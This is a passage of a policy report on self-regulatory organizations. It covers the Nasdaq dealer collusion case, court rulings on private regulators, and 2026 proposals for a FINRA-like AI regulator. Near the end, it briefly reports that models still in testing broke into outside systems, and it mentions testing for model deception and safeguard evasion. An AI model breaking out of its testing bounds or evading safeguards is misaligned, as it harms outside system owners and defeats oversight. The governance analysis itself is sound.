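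*Bid-ask spreads and the avoidance of odd-eighth quotes* (Barclay, 1997) reports another test, using 472 stocks that moved from Nasdaq to the New York or American exchange. Spreads fell sharply for the stocks that dealers had quoted in even eighths, but hardly at all for the others. If the first group had simply been more expensive to trade, its spreads should have stayed wide after the move.

Benston (2007), in *Did NASDAQ market makers successfully collude to increase spreads?*, repeated the test with more stocks and reached the opposite conclusion. He traced the difference to 21 thinly traded stocks with spreads of $1.50 or more. He also pointed out that some stocks in the comparison group already had the narrowest possible spread, so their spreads could not fall. When he excluded the stocks at both extremes, the even-eighth stocks no longer showed the larger drop.

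Both men had worked for an interested party. Barclay consulted for investors suing the dealers, and the NASD had hired Benston in 1995 to review the original research, though he said his later paper was independent. A finance journal rejected that paper, which doesn't make his objections wrong. Even he accepted that the tapes appeared to show some dealers trying to fix prices, which is illegal whether or not it works, but he doubted that the attempts were widespread or successful.

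The quotes alone could not have settled whether the dealers colluded, and the Justice Department called such parallel pricing inconclusive. The tapes and testimony make the case for collusion much stronger. They also weaken the argument about easy entry, because every dealer could see a newcomer's prices at once and refuse to trade with it. How much the convention cost investors is less certain, since spreads may have narrowed after 1994 for other reasons too.

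The economists' dispute matters less for judging the NASD. Its own committee members had told it that dealers were harassing competitors for offering better prices, and it had a legal duty to investigate.

### What the NASD knew

In August 1989 the New York Stock Exchange wrote to a Nasdaq-listed company, pointing to Nasdaq's wide spreads and inviting the company to switch. The NASD's Trading Committee, which consisted largely of dealers, discussed the letter on 27 June 1990. One member described an "ethic" against narrowing spreads, and two others said that anyone who tried it would get phone calls. NASD lawyers and market surveillance staff attended the meeting.

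The NASD committee decided that this was an internal matter for the Security Traders Association of New York, a trade group that had publicly endorsed the convention. The year before, the group's newsletter had told traders that breaking the convention was "clearly UNETHICAL".

Two years later, a senior NASD executive studied the question and reported in a memo to top management that the average spread had risen by 63% since early 1989, from 22.6 cents to 36.9 cents. He had only anecdotal evidence that dealers pressured anyone who narrowed a spread, but he had heard it from enough people to believe it. He recommended that the NASD protect dealers who narrowed spreads from harassment. The NASD did not investigate. When *Forbes* described the angry phone calls in August 1993, the same executive told his colleagues that he believed the account, and again the NASD did nothing.

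The SEC concluded that the NASD had treated wide spreads as a weakness in competing with the New York exchange, when it should have asked whether its members were breaking the law. After the professors' study appeared, the NASD publicly denied the problem and paid for research to discredit the finding. It had sometimes managed research this way before, and one contract with an outside economist let it stop publication by paying $1,000.

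### Dealers as rule-makers and judges

Dealers held most of the seats on the committees that ran the NASD's daily business. In each district, a committee of members decided whether to bring a disciplinary case, a role the SEC compared to a grand jury's. A staff investigator therefore needed permission from people in the industry before charging one of their competitors or trading partners. The same committee also judged the cases and approved or rejected new firms.

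The effect was clearest in how the NASD treated brokers who made heavy use of the Small Order Execution System (SOES), which automatically filled small orders at the posted prices. The SEC had made SOES compulsory for dealers in 1988 because investors could not reach dealers by phone during the crash of 1987. Dealers disliked the heavy users, who could trade against a price before the dealer had updated it. The NASD set up a phone line for reporting SOES violations and ran special examinations of these brokers. In New York, a committee made up largely of people from dealer firms delayed membership applications from firms that seemed likely to use SOES heavily, and pressed for limits on how they could use it.

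The NASD was much less eager to enforce the rule that dealers must honor their posted prices. It acted only on written complaints, which could take months to resolve, and a broker who won still did not get the trade. In 1994 the SOES brokers filed several thousand complaints, and an NASD committee threw out most of them using criteria that conflicted with the SEC's rule. In the four years to 1994, the NASD brought six formal cases of this kind against firms that also belonged to the New York exchange. It brought 13 in 1995, once it knew the SEC was concerned.

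The SEC acknowledged that some SOES brokers may well have broken the rules, but it objected to the imbalance. It also criticized the NASD for treating members as customers, for example by asking firms to rate the examiners who inspected them.

### Penalties and repairs

On 8 August, the SEC (1996) censured the NASD and ordered it to complete 14 tasks, most of them within a year. The NASD neither admitted nor denied the findings on its conduct. It paid no fine because it had committed to spend an extra $100 million over five years on surveillance, examinations, enforcement and internal audit.

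The 24 firms had settled with the Justice Department in July, also without admitting anything. The Department of Justice's *Justice Department Charges 24 Major Nasdaq Securities Firms with Fixing Transaction Costs* (1996) explains that the law did not allow the government to claim damages or fines in such a case. Instead, each firm agreed to record and listen to at least 3.5% of its Nasdaq traders' conversations, up to 70 hours a week, and to report suspected violations within ten business days. Government lawyers could also visit unannounced to listen in. Dealers separately settled investors' class-action lawsuits for roughly $1 billion (Benston says $925 million).

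The NASD had begun to reorganize before the SEC's order. In September 1995 a committee it had appointed, led by former senator Warren Rudman, recommended separating the regulator from the market. Early in 1996 the NASD put its regulatory work into one subsidiary, NASD Regulation, and the market into another. It also gave people from outside the industry a majority on its main board. The separation was incomplete because the NASD still owned both companies. It did not begin selling its stake in Nasdaq until 2000.

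The SEC's order went further in several ways:

- **Boards:** people from outside the industry had to hold at least half the seats on the NASD's boards and on its most important committees, a minimum that FINRA's present board only just meets.
- **Discipline:** the staff alone would decide whom to investigate and charge, and the district committees lost their say over both charges and new members. Lawyers would preside over hearings, though industry members would still be a majority on each panel.
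- **Records:** the NASD had to build an audit trail that followed each order from the customer's first contact to the final trade.
- **Outside checks:** an independent consultant would report on the NASD's progress, and the findings would go to the SEC as well as the NASD's board.

These changes made it harder for dealers to block a case, but did not remove their incentive to keep spreads wide. The SEC addressed that incentive with new trading rules of its own, which it phased in from January 1997. According to Simaan, Weaver and Whitcomb (2003), the most important change was that Nasdaq's public best price now included the prices dealers quoted on systems such as Instinet. Dealers could no longer offer one another better prices in private while small investors paid the wider spread.

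### Who caught it

The professors had price records detailed enough to reveal the pattern without the tapes or memos, and they had no stake in Nasdaq's reputation. AI developers publish no comparable record of their incidents. The NASD had the same prices, a staff of investigators and direct reports of harassment, but outsiders made the problem impossible to ignore. The professors could not compel anyone to testify or change any rules, though. Doing so took two government agencies, with their own investigators and legal powers, more than two years.

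The SEC was also partly responsible, as it accepted in its 1996 report. Its 1963 study of the securities markets had described dealers who shared customers' information, blackballed others and let committees set wide spreads, but the SEC supervised the NASD for the next three decades without stopping the convention.

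## The horse-racing authority and FINRA in court

The SEC had broad power over the NASD long before it used that power against the Nasdaq dealers. In American constitutional law, whether a supervisor has such power matters much more than how often it uses it. Two recent disputes, over horse racing and FINRA, have tested how much power a supervisor needs. The courts have left most of the supervised SRO model intact. But a private body now runs a serious legal risk if it issues urgent orders on its own authority, as an AI incident might require.

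### From coal prices to phone bills

The Constitution gives Congress the power to make laws and the president the power to carry them out. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, a private body may help exercise these powers only if a government agency keeps the final say. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, traced the doctrine to the coal industry of the 1930s in its horse-racing ruling, *State of Oklahoma et al. v. United States et al* (2025). In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let coal producers set wages for their competitors, calling it "delegation in its most obnoxious form". Congress then gave a federal commission the power to approve, reject or change the prices producers proposed, and the Court upheld this version in 1940.

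In June 2025 the Court returned to the question in FCC v. Consumers' Research. Telecommunications companies pay into a federal fund that subsidizes service for rural and low-income customers. A private nonprofit runs the fund day to day and estimates how much money it will need, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sets the charge. An advocacy group argued that Congress had given away its power to tax, partly to a private company. The Court rejected this argument 6–3. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the Federal Respondents* (2026) in the same horse-racing case points out that the Court relied on the facts that the nonprofit must follow the FCC's rules and that anyone it harms can ask the FCC to review the matter afresh.

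### A racing regulator modelled on FINRA

Thirty-eight states had their own rules for horse racing before 2020. More than 400 Thoroughbreds died of racing injuries in the United States in 2019, according to SCOTUSblog, and Congress passed a national law the next year. The law relies on a private nonprofit, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, to write and enforce rules on doping and track safety. The industry pays the Authority's costs, five of its nine directors come from outside the industry, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) supervises the Authority.

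Congress copied much of this from the law on FINRA but left out the SEC's power to change an SRO's rules. The FTC had to approve any proposal that was consistent with the statute, even one it thought unwise. When the Authority issued rules on horseshoes, the FTC told critics that it could not question the Authority's choices. The Fifth Circuit, the appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, gives this example in *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black* (2026), the latest of its three rulings. In its first ruling, in November 2022, the court struck down the law because a private body made the final decisions on policy.

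Congress fixed this in about six weeks by giving the FTC power to "abrogate, add to, and modify" the Authority's rules, almost the same words as in the securities law. No appeals court has since found fault with how the Authority makes rules.

FERC cannot rewrite NERC's standards either, but it can reject a standard that it thinks is against the public interest, which the FTC could not do in 2022. NERC would therefore probably survive a similar court challenge. An AI statute would be safer still if it gave the supervising agency the power to rewrite rules, as the SEC can with FINRA's.

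The appeals courts then split over a different part of the law, the Authority's power to enforce its rules:

| Date | Court | Rulemaking | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | Fifth Circuit | Struck down | Not decided |
| March 2023 | Sixth Circuit | Upheld as amended | Upheld |
| July 2024 | Fifth Circuit | Upheld as amended | Struck down |
| September 2024 | Eighth Circuit | Upheld as amended | Upheld |
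| December 2025 | Sixth Circuit | Upheld again | Upheld again |
| June 2026 | Fifth Circuit | Upheld again | Struck down again |

In October 2024 the Supreme Court put the Fifth Circuit's July ruling on hold. On 30 June 2025, days after deciding Consumers' Research, it set aside the latest judgment of each of the three courts and told them to reconsider. Two have done so and reached the same conclusions as before. The Eighth Circuit had not ruled again by August 2026.

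### Is a review at the end enough?

The Authority can investigate, issue subpoenas, search stables, impose fines and sue, and the statute does not require it to ask the FTC first. Anyone it penalizes can appeal to an administrative law judge at the FTC and then to the commissioners, and each considers the case afresh.

The Fifth Circuit concluded that the FTC's review comes too late. It compared the Authority to a car club that a city allows to stop speeding drivers and write tickets. The club would be enforcing the speed limit even if the mayor might cancel a ticket later. Penalties can also take effect before the appeal is over, and cases that settle never reach the FTC.

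One of the court's examples is a veterinarian who had two buckets of a newly banned substance in his trailer. He had bought it long before the ban and forgotten about it. Private investigators searched the trailer, and the Authority fined him $5,000 and barred him from practice for 14 months. The administrative law judge upheld the penalty, and the FTC declined to review it. By June 2026 the Authority's website listed 3,307 enforcement rulings.

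The Sixth Circuit stressed that the challengers were attacking the whole law in advance, so they had to show that no use of the enforcement powers could be lawful. The court easily identified a lawful use. If a film shows a jockey whipping a horse too often, the Authority can propose a penalty, and the FTC can delay it, watch the same film and decide for itself. The FTC can also write rules to restrain an overzealous Authority. The court did not decide whether a particular search or subpoena might go too far.

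The two courts therefore disagree less than their results suggest. If private investigators searched a trainer's stable without the FTC's knowledge, the trainer might still win in the Sixth Circuit. But the Fifth Circuit better describes how a regulator affects people, since an investigation can burden them even if it ends without a penalty.

*The Fifth Circuit's Holding in National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association* (2025), a comment in a Washington University law journal, argues that the enforcement ruling is flawed and could do great damage outside racing. FINRA could be affected because its staff also demand documents and bring charges without asking the SEC. But FINRA may have a stronger defence than the Authority because the SEC can take action against brokers itself and can restrict FINRA's activities if FINRA enforces the law badly.

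In August 2026 the government and the Authority each asked the Supreme Court to review the Fifth Circuit's decision. The Department of Justice told the Court that the Authority had never issued a subpoena or sought an injunction. The Department also cited a rule that the FTC approved on 19 December 2025, under which the Authority needs the FTC's permission before doing either.

### Alpine and the expulsion that could not wait

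FINRA accused Alpine Securities, a brokerage, of violating an earlier cease-and-desist order and began a fast-track proceeding that could have expelled the firm immediately, before the SEC had reviewed the case. Alpine sued, arguing that FINRA was either a private body with too little supervision or a government body whose officials had not been properly appointed.

On 22 November 2024 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, gave Alpine part of what it wanted. FINRA could not expel the firm until the SEC had fully reviewed the decision or Alpine had missed the deadline to seek review, as Stradley's *D.C. Circuit Ruling* explains. Expulsion from FINRA means expulsion from the industry, according to Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2024). A firm expelled before SEC review might close before the SEC could reverse the decision.

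The court allowed the fast-track proceeding to continue, as WSHB's *Challenging FINRA's Authority* notes. The court treated expulsion differently from other penalties because a later SEC ruling cannot repair the damage, according to Notice & Comment, a blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation. Judge Justin Walker would have stopped the proceeding too. In this preliminary ruling, the judges found that Alpine was likely to win on expulsion, but they did not decide whether FINRA's officials needed a government appointment.

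Alpine asked the Supreme Court to hear its wider challenge, but the Court declined in 2025. Carlton Fields' *U.S. Supreme Court Denies Alpine's Petition Challenging Constitutionality of FINRA Enforcement* calls this a significant victory for FINRA "at least for the time being". FINRA kept its structure and most of its powers, but it must let the SEC review an expulsion before it takes effect.

### The working test

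The supervisor must be able to reject or change the private body's proposed rules on policy grounds. The private body can draft nearly all of the rules, and the courts have not required the supervisor to show that it often rejects them.

For enforcement, the supervisor must at least conduct a full review of penalties and have the power to suspend them while it decides. Under the D.C. Circuit's reasoning, the review must come before a penalty takes effect if a later reversal could not repair the damage. In the Fifth Circuit's three states, the supervisor must also control the decisions to investigate, search, charge and sue. A national AI body would have to plan for this stricter rule, since a developer with an office in Texas could probably bring its case there.

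Funding has caused less legal trouble. A private body can calculate what it needs and collect the money if it follows the supervisor's rules. Consumers' Research suggests that the supervisor should set or approve the charge, and that Congress should say what the money is for and how to decide when there is enough. FERC already approves NERC's budget each year, which would be a safe arrangement to copy. A body that could raise its own assessments without approval would be much easier to challenge in court.

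The horse-racing challengers also argued that the law let people regulate their own competitors. The Fifth Circuit rejected this claim, and the trial judge had found no proof that the Authority's directors had a financial interest in regulating competitors. An AI body would be more vulnerable to the same claim if executives of three laboratories could vote to hold back a fourth's model.

### A supervisor whom the president can fire

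All of these tests give the supervisor more control, and in June 2026 the Supreme Court gave the president more control over supervisors. President Trump had removed Rebecca Slaughter from the FTC in March 2025. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* reports that her dismissal letter called her service "inconsistent with [the] Administration's priorities". By law a president could remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and the Court had upheld that limit in 1935 in *Humphrey's Executor*.

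On 29 June 2026, in Trump v. Slaughter, the Supreme Court overruled the precedent by six votes to three. Congress can no longer protect the heads of agencies that exercise executive power from being fired at will, according to Sidley's *The End of the Independent Agency* (2026). The National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* reports that the Court ruled against Trump the same day in a case about a Federal Reserve governor. An AI supervisor would probably look much more like the FTC than like a central bank.

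Somin (2026), in *Can Trump v. Slaughter be Used to Challenge the Continued Legality*, asks whether the decision makes some agencies unlawful altogether, because Congress might never have created them without their independence. If a court accepted this argument about an SRO's supervising agency, the SRO would lose the oversight that makes it lawful.

The more immediate consequence is that a president who dislikes an SRO's decision can press the supervisor to reverse it and fire commissioners who refuse. An SRO that wants to be independent of the White House must therefore rely more on its own board, and on the rules for who chooses the governors, how long they serve and who can dismiss them. A determined board can still open an inquiry, propose a rule or publish its findings, but it cannot keep a penalty in force once the supervisor has cancelled it.

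Slaughter would matter less if CAISI supervised the AI body, because presidents could already fire the commerce secretary, who oversees it, at will.

### Must the president appoint FINRA's officials?

The Washington Legal Foundation, which litigates for free-market causes, thinks the model is unlawful. Morgan (2026), in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, argues from the Constitution's Appointments Clause, which requires people who wield significant federal power to be officers of the United States. The president appoints officers with the Senate's consent, though Congress can let the president, a court or a department head appoint lesser officers alone. FINRA's staff examine firms, enforce federal law and write rules, but none of them was appointed this way. Morgan writes that "the presidency can't be privatized" and concludes that there can be no FINRA for AI because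 FINRA is unconstitutional. The foundation has made the same argument in court in Kielczewski v. SEC.

The best reply comes from the Fifth Circuit, which is not sympathetic to private regulators. It held that the horse-racing Authority's directors are not subject to the Appointments Clause because the Authority is not part of the government under a 1995 precedent about the railway company Amtrak. The trial judge had reasoned that the government did not create the Authority and does not appoint its directors. FINRA is also a private corporation, and the government does not choose its governors. But the Fifth Circuit said it was following current Supreme Court precedent, which the Supreme Court could change.

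This reply limits how Congress could protect an AI body from capture. One obvious safeguard is to let the government choose most of the board. But if Congress also created the body by statute, a court might well treat it as part of the government, and its directors would then need proper appointments. Congress could let the commerce secretary, for instance, appoint them, but after Slaughter, directors appointed this way might be as easy to fire as an FTC commissioner. A privately chosen board avoids both problems but gives the companies more room to influence who sits on it.

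Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law is more sympathetic to the idea in his paper *Move Fast and Delegate Things*, which Legal Theory Blog presents in *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026). He sees a serious argument for giving private experts substantial power over AI. The government knows less about the technology than the laboratories do, its procedures are slow and sometimes arbitrary, and other countries might accept an independent evaluator more readily than an American agency. But he considers the argument incomplete, because self-regulation has failed repeatedly in similar ways and its advocates may not fully acknowledge the constitutional barriers.

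Supporters can answer that Congress removed one such barrier for horse racing in six weeks by adding a single power to the statute. That is a fair reply on rulemaking but less convincing on enforcement, where the courts still disagree. Frazier's first point also raises a problem for both sides, because a supervisor that knows much less than the private body may approve whatever that body sends. This might be legal, since the supervisor could have refused, but it would do little to protect the public.

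### Three orders an AI body might give

No court has ruled on a supervised self-regulatory organization for AI, so its powers can only be predicted from the racing and FINRA cases. Three orders seem most likely to cause a dispute.

The first is an order to block a release. A short delay costs the company money but does not close it, so the order is milder than Alpine's expulsion. It would be easiest to defend if the supervisor had already adopted a rule barring developers from releasing a model until it passes certain tests. The private body would then only report that the model had not passed, and the developer could ask the supervisor to check. An open-ended ban at the body's discretion would be much harder to defend. A model can be out of date within months, so a long delay might do damage that no later ruling could repair.

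An order to withdraw a model already in use is closer to expulsion. Customers may have built products on the model and may not come back. For a company with one main model, withdrawal could stop most of its income. Under the D.C. Circuit's reasoning, the supervisor would probably have to review such an order before it took effect, at least if the order had no time limit.

Demands for incident logs seem less severe by comparison, and courts in most of the country might uphold them. FINRA's staff still demand documents without asking the SEC, and the Alpine ruling did not stop them. But the Fifth Circuit counts subpoenas and searches as executive power, so it would probably want the supervisor to approve a demand before it went out. Disclosure is also hard to reverse when a log contains trade secrets. Congress could avoid most of these problems by putting the duty to report and the list of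 records to hand over in the statute or the supervisor's own rules, so that the private body would receive reports the law already required.

Warnings carry the least legal risk, because a body that tells every laboratory about a new attack and advises them to check their systems is not ordering anyone to act. NERC's alerts work in much the same way.

### How to make an emergency order lawful

The FTC's December 2025 rule lets the private body prepare a subpoena or lawsuit but leaves the decision to the government. An AI statute could follow this model for emergencies, with a much faster process.

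At two in the morning, for example, the incident unit might learn that criminals are using a released model to hack into hospitals. Its engineers would ask the developer to restrict the model voluntarily. If the developer refused, they would send a draft order and a page of evidence to the supervisor's duty official, who would be on call at all hours. The official could question the engineers and the developer by phone, then sign the order, change it or reject it. If the official signed it, the order would be the supervisor's, and the private body would have given only advice.

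Several details would make the order easier to defend:

- It should restrict as little as possible. Blocking one feature or a group of accounts is easier to justify than withdrawing the whole model.
- It should expire within days unless the supervisor renews it after hearing from the developer, who could also ask a court to suspend it at once.
- An order about logs could begin by forbidding the developer to delete them, and leave the argument over who may read them until morning.
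- The official who signs should be a properly appointed officer, or act under the written authority of one, which would answer much of Morgan's objection.

Courts have long allowed officials to act first and hold a hearing afterwards when the danger is urgent. In 1908, for example, the Supreme Court let Chicago's health inspectors seize spoiled poultry from a cold-storage warehouse without a prior hearing. Those inspectors worked for the city, which is why the government's signature matters so much when a private self-regulator takes urgent action.

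Congress should put the sign-off in the statute instead of leaving it to the supervisor's rules. The FTC's new rule was six months old when the Fifth Circuit struck down the Authority's enforcement powers again, and the court based its decision on what the statute itself allowed. A later FTC could also repeal the rule.

The duty official would need enough technical help to judge the evidence, or the signature would be a formality. The official would work for an agency whose head the president can dismiss, so the White House could block an order against a favored company or demand one against a company it disliked. The statute could discourage this by requiring the official to record each White House request, the answer and the reasons, and send the record to Congress within a few days, though a president willing to bear the criticism could still interfere.

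## The 2026 proposals for an AI regulator modelled on FINRA, and what was adopted instead

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order inviting AI developers to let the government examine their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft set the limit at 90 days, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The order is explicitly voluntary and disclaims any power to license models, as Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) explains. It also provides for a tier of "trusted partners" and a clearinghouse for sharing software vulnerabilities. The law firm warned that companies might come to treat the scheme as compulsory.

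The government took a much harder line with Anthropic. On 12 June the Commerce Department imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the company's best models, and Anthropic disabled two of them, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. They returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Fortune's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework it reviewed today* (2026) reports that Anthropic had worked with the government in the meantime to strengthen the models' security. OpenAI then changed its Sol model significantly at the government's request before releasing it. Both companies called the government's demands excessive for the safety problems officials had identified.

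Export law proved a quick way to take a released model offline, but Congress wrote it to keep sensitive technology from foreigners, not to manage AI incidents. The government had published no standard for when it would impose such controls or how a developer could get them lifted. The restrictions on both companies ended through informal negotiations, according to Thomas, who thought that by July neither the developers nor the government believed this improvised approach was working.

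### From a law student's article to the Treasury

In April, Thomas, then a student at Harvard Law School, proposed a supervised SRO for AI. Google took up the idea two months later in *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026), which links to his article, and called its version a frontier AI regulatory organization, or FARO. Walker (2026), Google's president of global affairs, introduced the paper on 25 June and described the idea as a middle way between over-regulation and no regulation.

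On 14 July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published his own plan, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. It called for a "Standards Body" modelled on FINRA that would test the most capable models before release. He hoped to have it running "before year-end" (Axios, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed the plan, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk called it thoughtful (Kahn, *A FINRA for AI*, 2026). David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar and generally an opponent of technology regulation, thought it better than having the government regulate frontier AI directly.

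Three days after the essay, Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan. The story also ran in Claims Journal as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). The sources said the new regulator would report to the SEC. They also said the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, was reviewing the plan, but Trump had not yet seen it. The plan was meant to satisfy both Wall Street firms worried about AI-assisted cyberattacks and AI companies tired of unpredictable government demands. It would give both industries a larger role in setting safety standards.

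In 2025 the policy analyst Dean Ball had already proposed that the government certify private governing bodies, which AI developers could choose to join in return for protection from lawsuits. Ball's scheme would allow several competing bodies, whereas the 2026 plans have one. Thomas writes that under this kind of "private governance", every member would lose its legal protection if one member's safety lapse led the government to decertify the body, so companies would want to join a body with strict rules and careful members. He doubts that this would work for bodies with very few members, because there would be too little peer pressure. He would require a minimum membership, which brings the scheme close to an SRO.

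A California bill, SB 813, also offers legal benefits to AI companies that pass a check by private organizations licensed by a state commission. Thomas objects mainly that companies could choose not to take part, so a developer that spent heavily on safety would still have to compete with others that did not.

### Four plans compared

All four plans would put a FINRA-style body under a federal supervisor. The Thomas, Google and Hassabis plans would have the industry pay most or all of the body's costs, but it remains unclear how the Bessent plan would be funded.

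| | Thomas (July version) | Google | Hassabis | Bessent plan, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Supervisor** | New agency built from part of CAISI | Commerce, Treasury, Energy or another agency | Federal, but no agency named | SEC |
| **Members** | Developers above a training-compute threshold | The same threshold at first, then a test of capability | Developers whose models reach set benchmark scores | Not known |
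| **Board** | Independent majority, with elected industry governors | Independent and industry directors | Includes independent experts and open-source representatives | Not known |
| **Funding** | Levy on companies that supply computing power | Industry | Mostly industry | Not known |
| **Checks** | Safety tests and audits, including of internal models | Annual audits of procedures, later of the models themselves | Tests up to 30 days before release | Safety vetting, details not known |
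| **Enforcement** | Lighter sanctions from the SRO, suspensions and large fines from the supervisor | Binding rules, penalties not specified | Voluntary at first, later a condition of US release | Not known |
| **After release** | Audits of monitoring, and power to suspend a model | Response plans checked before release | Developers help fix critical vulnerabilities | Not known |

The choice of supervisor matters because that agency would have to judge the private body's work. Thomas says the SEC has unmatched experience with SROs but lacks the technical staff and security clearances to assess how a model could help with cyberattacks or bioweapons. The SEC could hire such people, but it would start from almost nothing. He also objects to the other candidates, saying that the FTC and the FCC have political baggage, the Energy Department has no regulatory culture, and the Treasury is too far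 from the technology.

In April he had wanted Congress to create a new agency and leave CAISI alone. By July he preferred to split CAISI, moving its model testing into a new supervisor within the Commerce Department and leaving its standards work with NIST. One reason was that, after Trump v. Slaughter, a new commission would offer less protection from politics. CAISI's leadership has also been unstable. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months, Kahn reports, and the administration had dropped its first choice, Colin Burns, because he had once worked for Anthropic. If work at a frontier laboratory disqualifies people from the job, the supervisor will struggle to find a leader who understands what the SRO's engineers tell it.

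Membership is harder to define for AI than for stockbrokers. Thomas and Google would both start with developers that have trained a model using at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. This threshold is easy to apply, but it measures the size of the training run rather than what the model can do. Although it would start with compute, Google prefers to define the frontier by capability, as does Hassabis. In Hassabis's plan the Standards Body chooses the benchmarks, so it would decide which companies it regulates. Thomas gives that decision to the supervisor, because existing members might set the criteria to suit themselves.

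Foreign developers would have to meet the same standards to reach American customers. Under Thomas's plan they would have no vote, and cloud companies could not offer a foreign model until the SRO had certified it. The supervisor would keep a register of approved open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. An American company deploying one would have to attest that it had not weakened the safeguards. If an approved model later proved dangerous, the supervisor could remove it from the register, and law-abiding companies would stop offering it, but copies already on private computers would still work.

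Thomas also revised his plan for the board, from a seat for every member company in April to a smaller number of industry governors elected by the companies in July. Independent governors would outnumber them by two or three. Hassabis wants leading technical experts on the board, but Thomas thinks the staff should supply most of the expertise and that a good governor would be more like an activist investor, someone practised at questioning management.

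### Tests, audits and penalties

Under Google's plan, each developer would publish a safety framework, and an auditor would check once a year whether the company had followed it. Auditors would at first work from a fixed set of documents, such as the technical summaries that developers publish with their models. The company could correct problems before the auditor finished the report, which would then go confidentially to the FARO. Walker describes the audits as voluntary. They could begin quickly because most laboratories already have such frameworks, but a company could pass by following a weak one. Google would add audits of the models themselves once the FARO had agreed on technical standards.

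The Standards Body Hassabis proposes would test the models themselves for dangerous cyber and biological capabilities, signs of deception and attempts to get around safety limits. It would update the tests perhaps every three months. Eventually it would write its own tests and keep them secret from the laboratories, so that they could not train their models to pass. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the laboratories if the danger became serious enough. Hassabis does not explain who would make that decision or how the companies would avoid breaking competition law. Thomas proposes a statutory exception to that law.

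Thomas calls enforcement the least developed part of the proposals and offers the most detail on it. SRO staff would audit a model from the choice of training data to its monitoring after release. Most disputes would end in an agreement to fix the problem. The rest would go to a formal decision, with appeals to the board, the supervisor and then a federal court. In his April example, a model scores above a set level on a test of biological risk, and the rules require more tests before release. If the developer releases it anyway, the SRO can suspend the model and fine the company. By July, his proposal gave the supervisor the power to impose suspensions and substantial fines, which also makes them more likely to survive a legal challenge.

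Thomas borrows from FERC and the SEC to keep the SRO from stalling. The supervisor could ask the SRO for a rule on a particular subject by a deadline, as FERC can, and write the rule itself if the SRO's response was inadequate, as the SEC can. With that second power, FERC could have written the cold-weather standard itself when NERC was slow to act.

All of this would need a statute. As a first step, Thomas suggests the president use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial mobilization, to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers that would shield them from antitrust suits. The government could then buy AI only from companies that met standards CAISI had approved. That would give developers a commercial reason to take part, though a weak one for those that sell little to the government.

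### What happens after release

Suppose a user finds a way around a model's safeguards two weeks after its release and uses it to break into payroll systems. Under Google's plan, the FARO would have checked before the release that the developer had a response plan, which the developer would now follow. The paper does not explain when the FARO would hear about the break-ins. Google wants a unified national framework that includes incident reporting, and has supported state laws that require it, but doesn't specify who would receive the reports or how soon. If nobody settled those details, the FARO might first learn the specifics of the incident from the annual audit.

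Hassabis covers incident response in one sentence, saying that laboratories would "work with the Standards Body to address any critical post-release vulnerabilities". The body would be well placed to help because it would already have tested the model and would have its own engineers and computing power. He does not say who would decide whether a vulnerability is critical, or whether the body would warn other developers whose models might have the same weakness.

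Thomas comes closer to proposing an incident unit. Under his plan, safety officers named by each developer would form a standing committee, modelled on NERC's main technical committee, that could report emerging risks directly to the SRO's board. In the payroll case, the developer's safety officer could alert the board and counterparts at rival laboratories, and the supervisor could suspend the model. But a committee isn't staffed overnight, as the E-ISAC's watch desk is. Thomas also sets no reporting deadline and doesn't say whether a safety officer's warning could be used as evidence against the officer's own company.

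Checks tied to a model's release may also start too late. In the intrusions of summer 2026, models that developers were still testing broke into outside systems. Google and Hassabis build their checks around a model's launch, so they could miss a dangerous test months earlier. Thomas would require even models used only by the developer's staff to pass safety evaluations. His rule would cover more of the danger, although a model can also do damage during an evaluation.

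The Bessent plan may address all this, but nothing about incidents has become public. The clearinghouse in the June order is more relevant than most of the proposals because it is meant for sharing information about vulnerabilities. Ropes & Gray advised companies to consider the risks to their intellectual property and competitive position before joining. The companies' lawyers would also want to know how the government might use the information they shared, much as utilities' lawyers do with the E-ISAC.

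### Can Congress copy FINRA?

The Cato Institute accepts that outside experts could test AI models well, but doubts that one private body should do everything supporters of the idea propose. Such a body might write standards, license auditors, demand records, settle disputes, certify models and impose fines. Cato argues that a body with so much power would attract close federal supervision, partly because the courts require it, and would therefore follow FINRA's path from self-regulation toward federal control.

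Cato's alternative is a set of "mini-FINRAs". One for cyber risks could answer to CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency, and one for biological risks to the Department of Health and Human Services. CAISI would decide which models count as frontier and set a minimum level of testing that each mini-FINRA must meet. Private evaluators could compete to design better tests. A federal agency would either make any decision to force disclosure, punish a company or stop a release, or promptly review the decision before it took effect.

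This division suits testing better than emergencies. A laboratory that loses control of a model may not know at first whether the problem is cyber, biological or both, and it should not have to decide which body to contact. Somebody would have to run a single point of contact, and Cato's plan makes CAISI the obvious candidate. Thomas raises another difficulty with layered schemes like this. The supervising body has to run its own tests to check private evaluators' work, so the government needs much of the expertise it hoped to leave to others. Cato's point about coercion is harder to answer, and Thomas partly accepts it by reserving the heaviest penalties for the supervisor.

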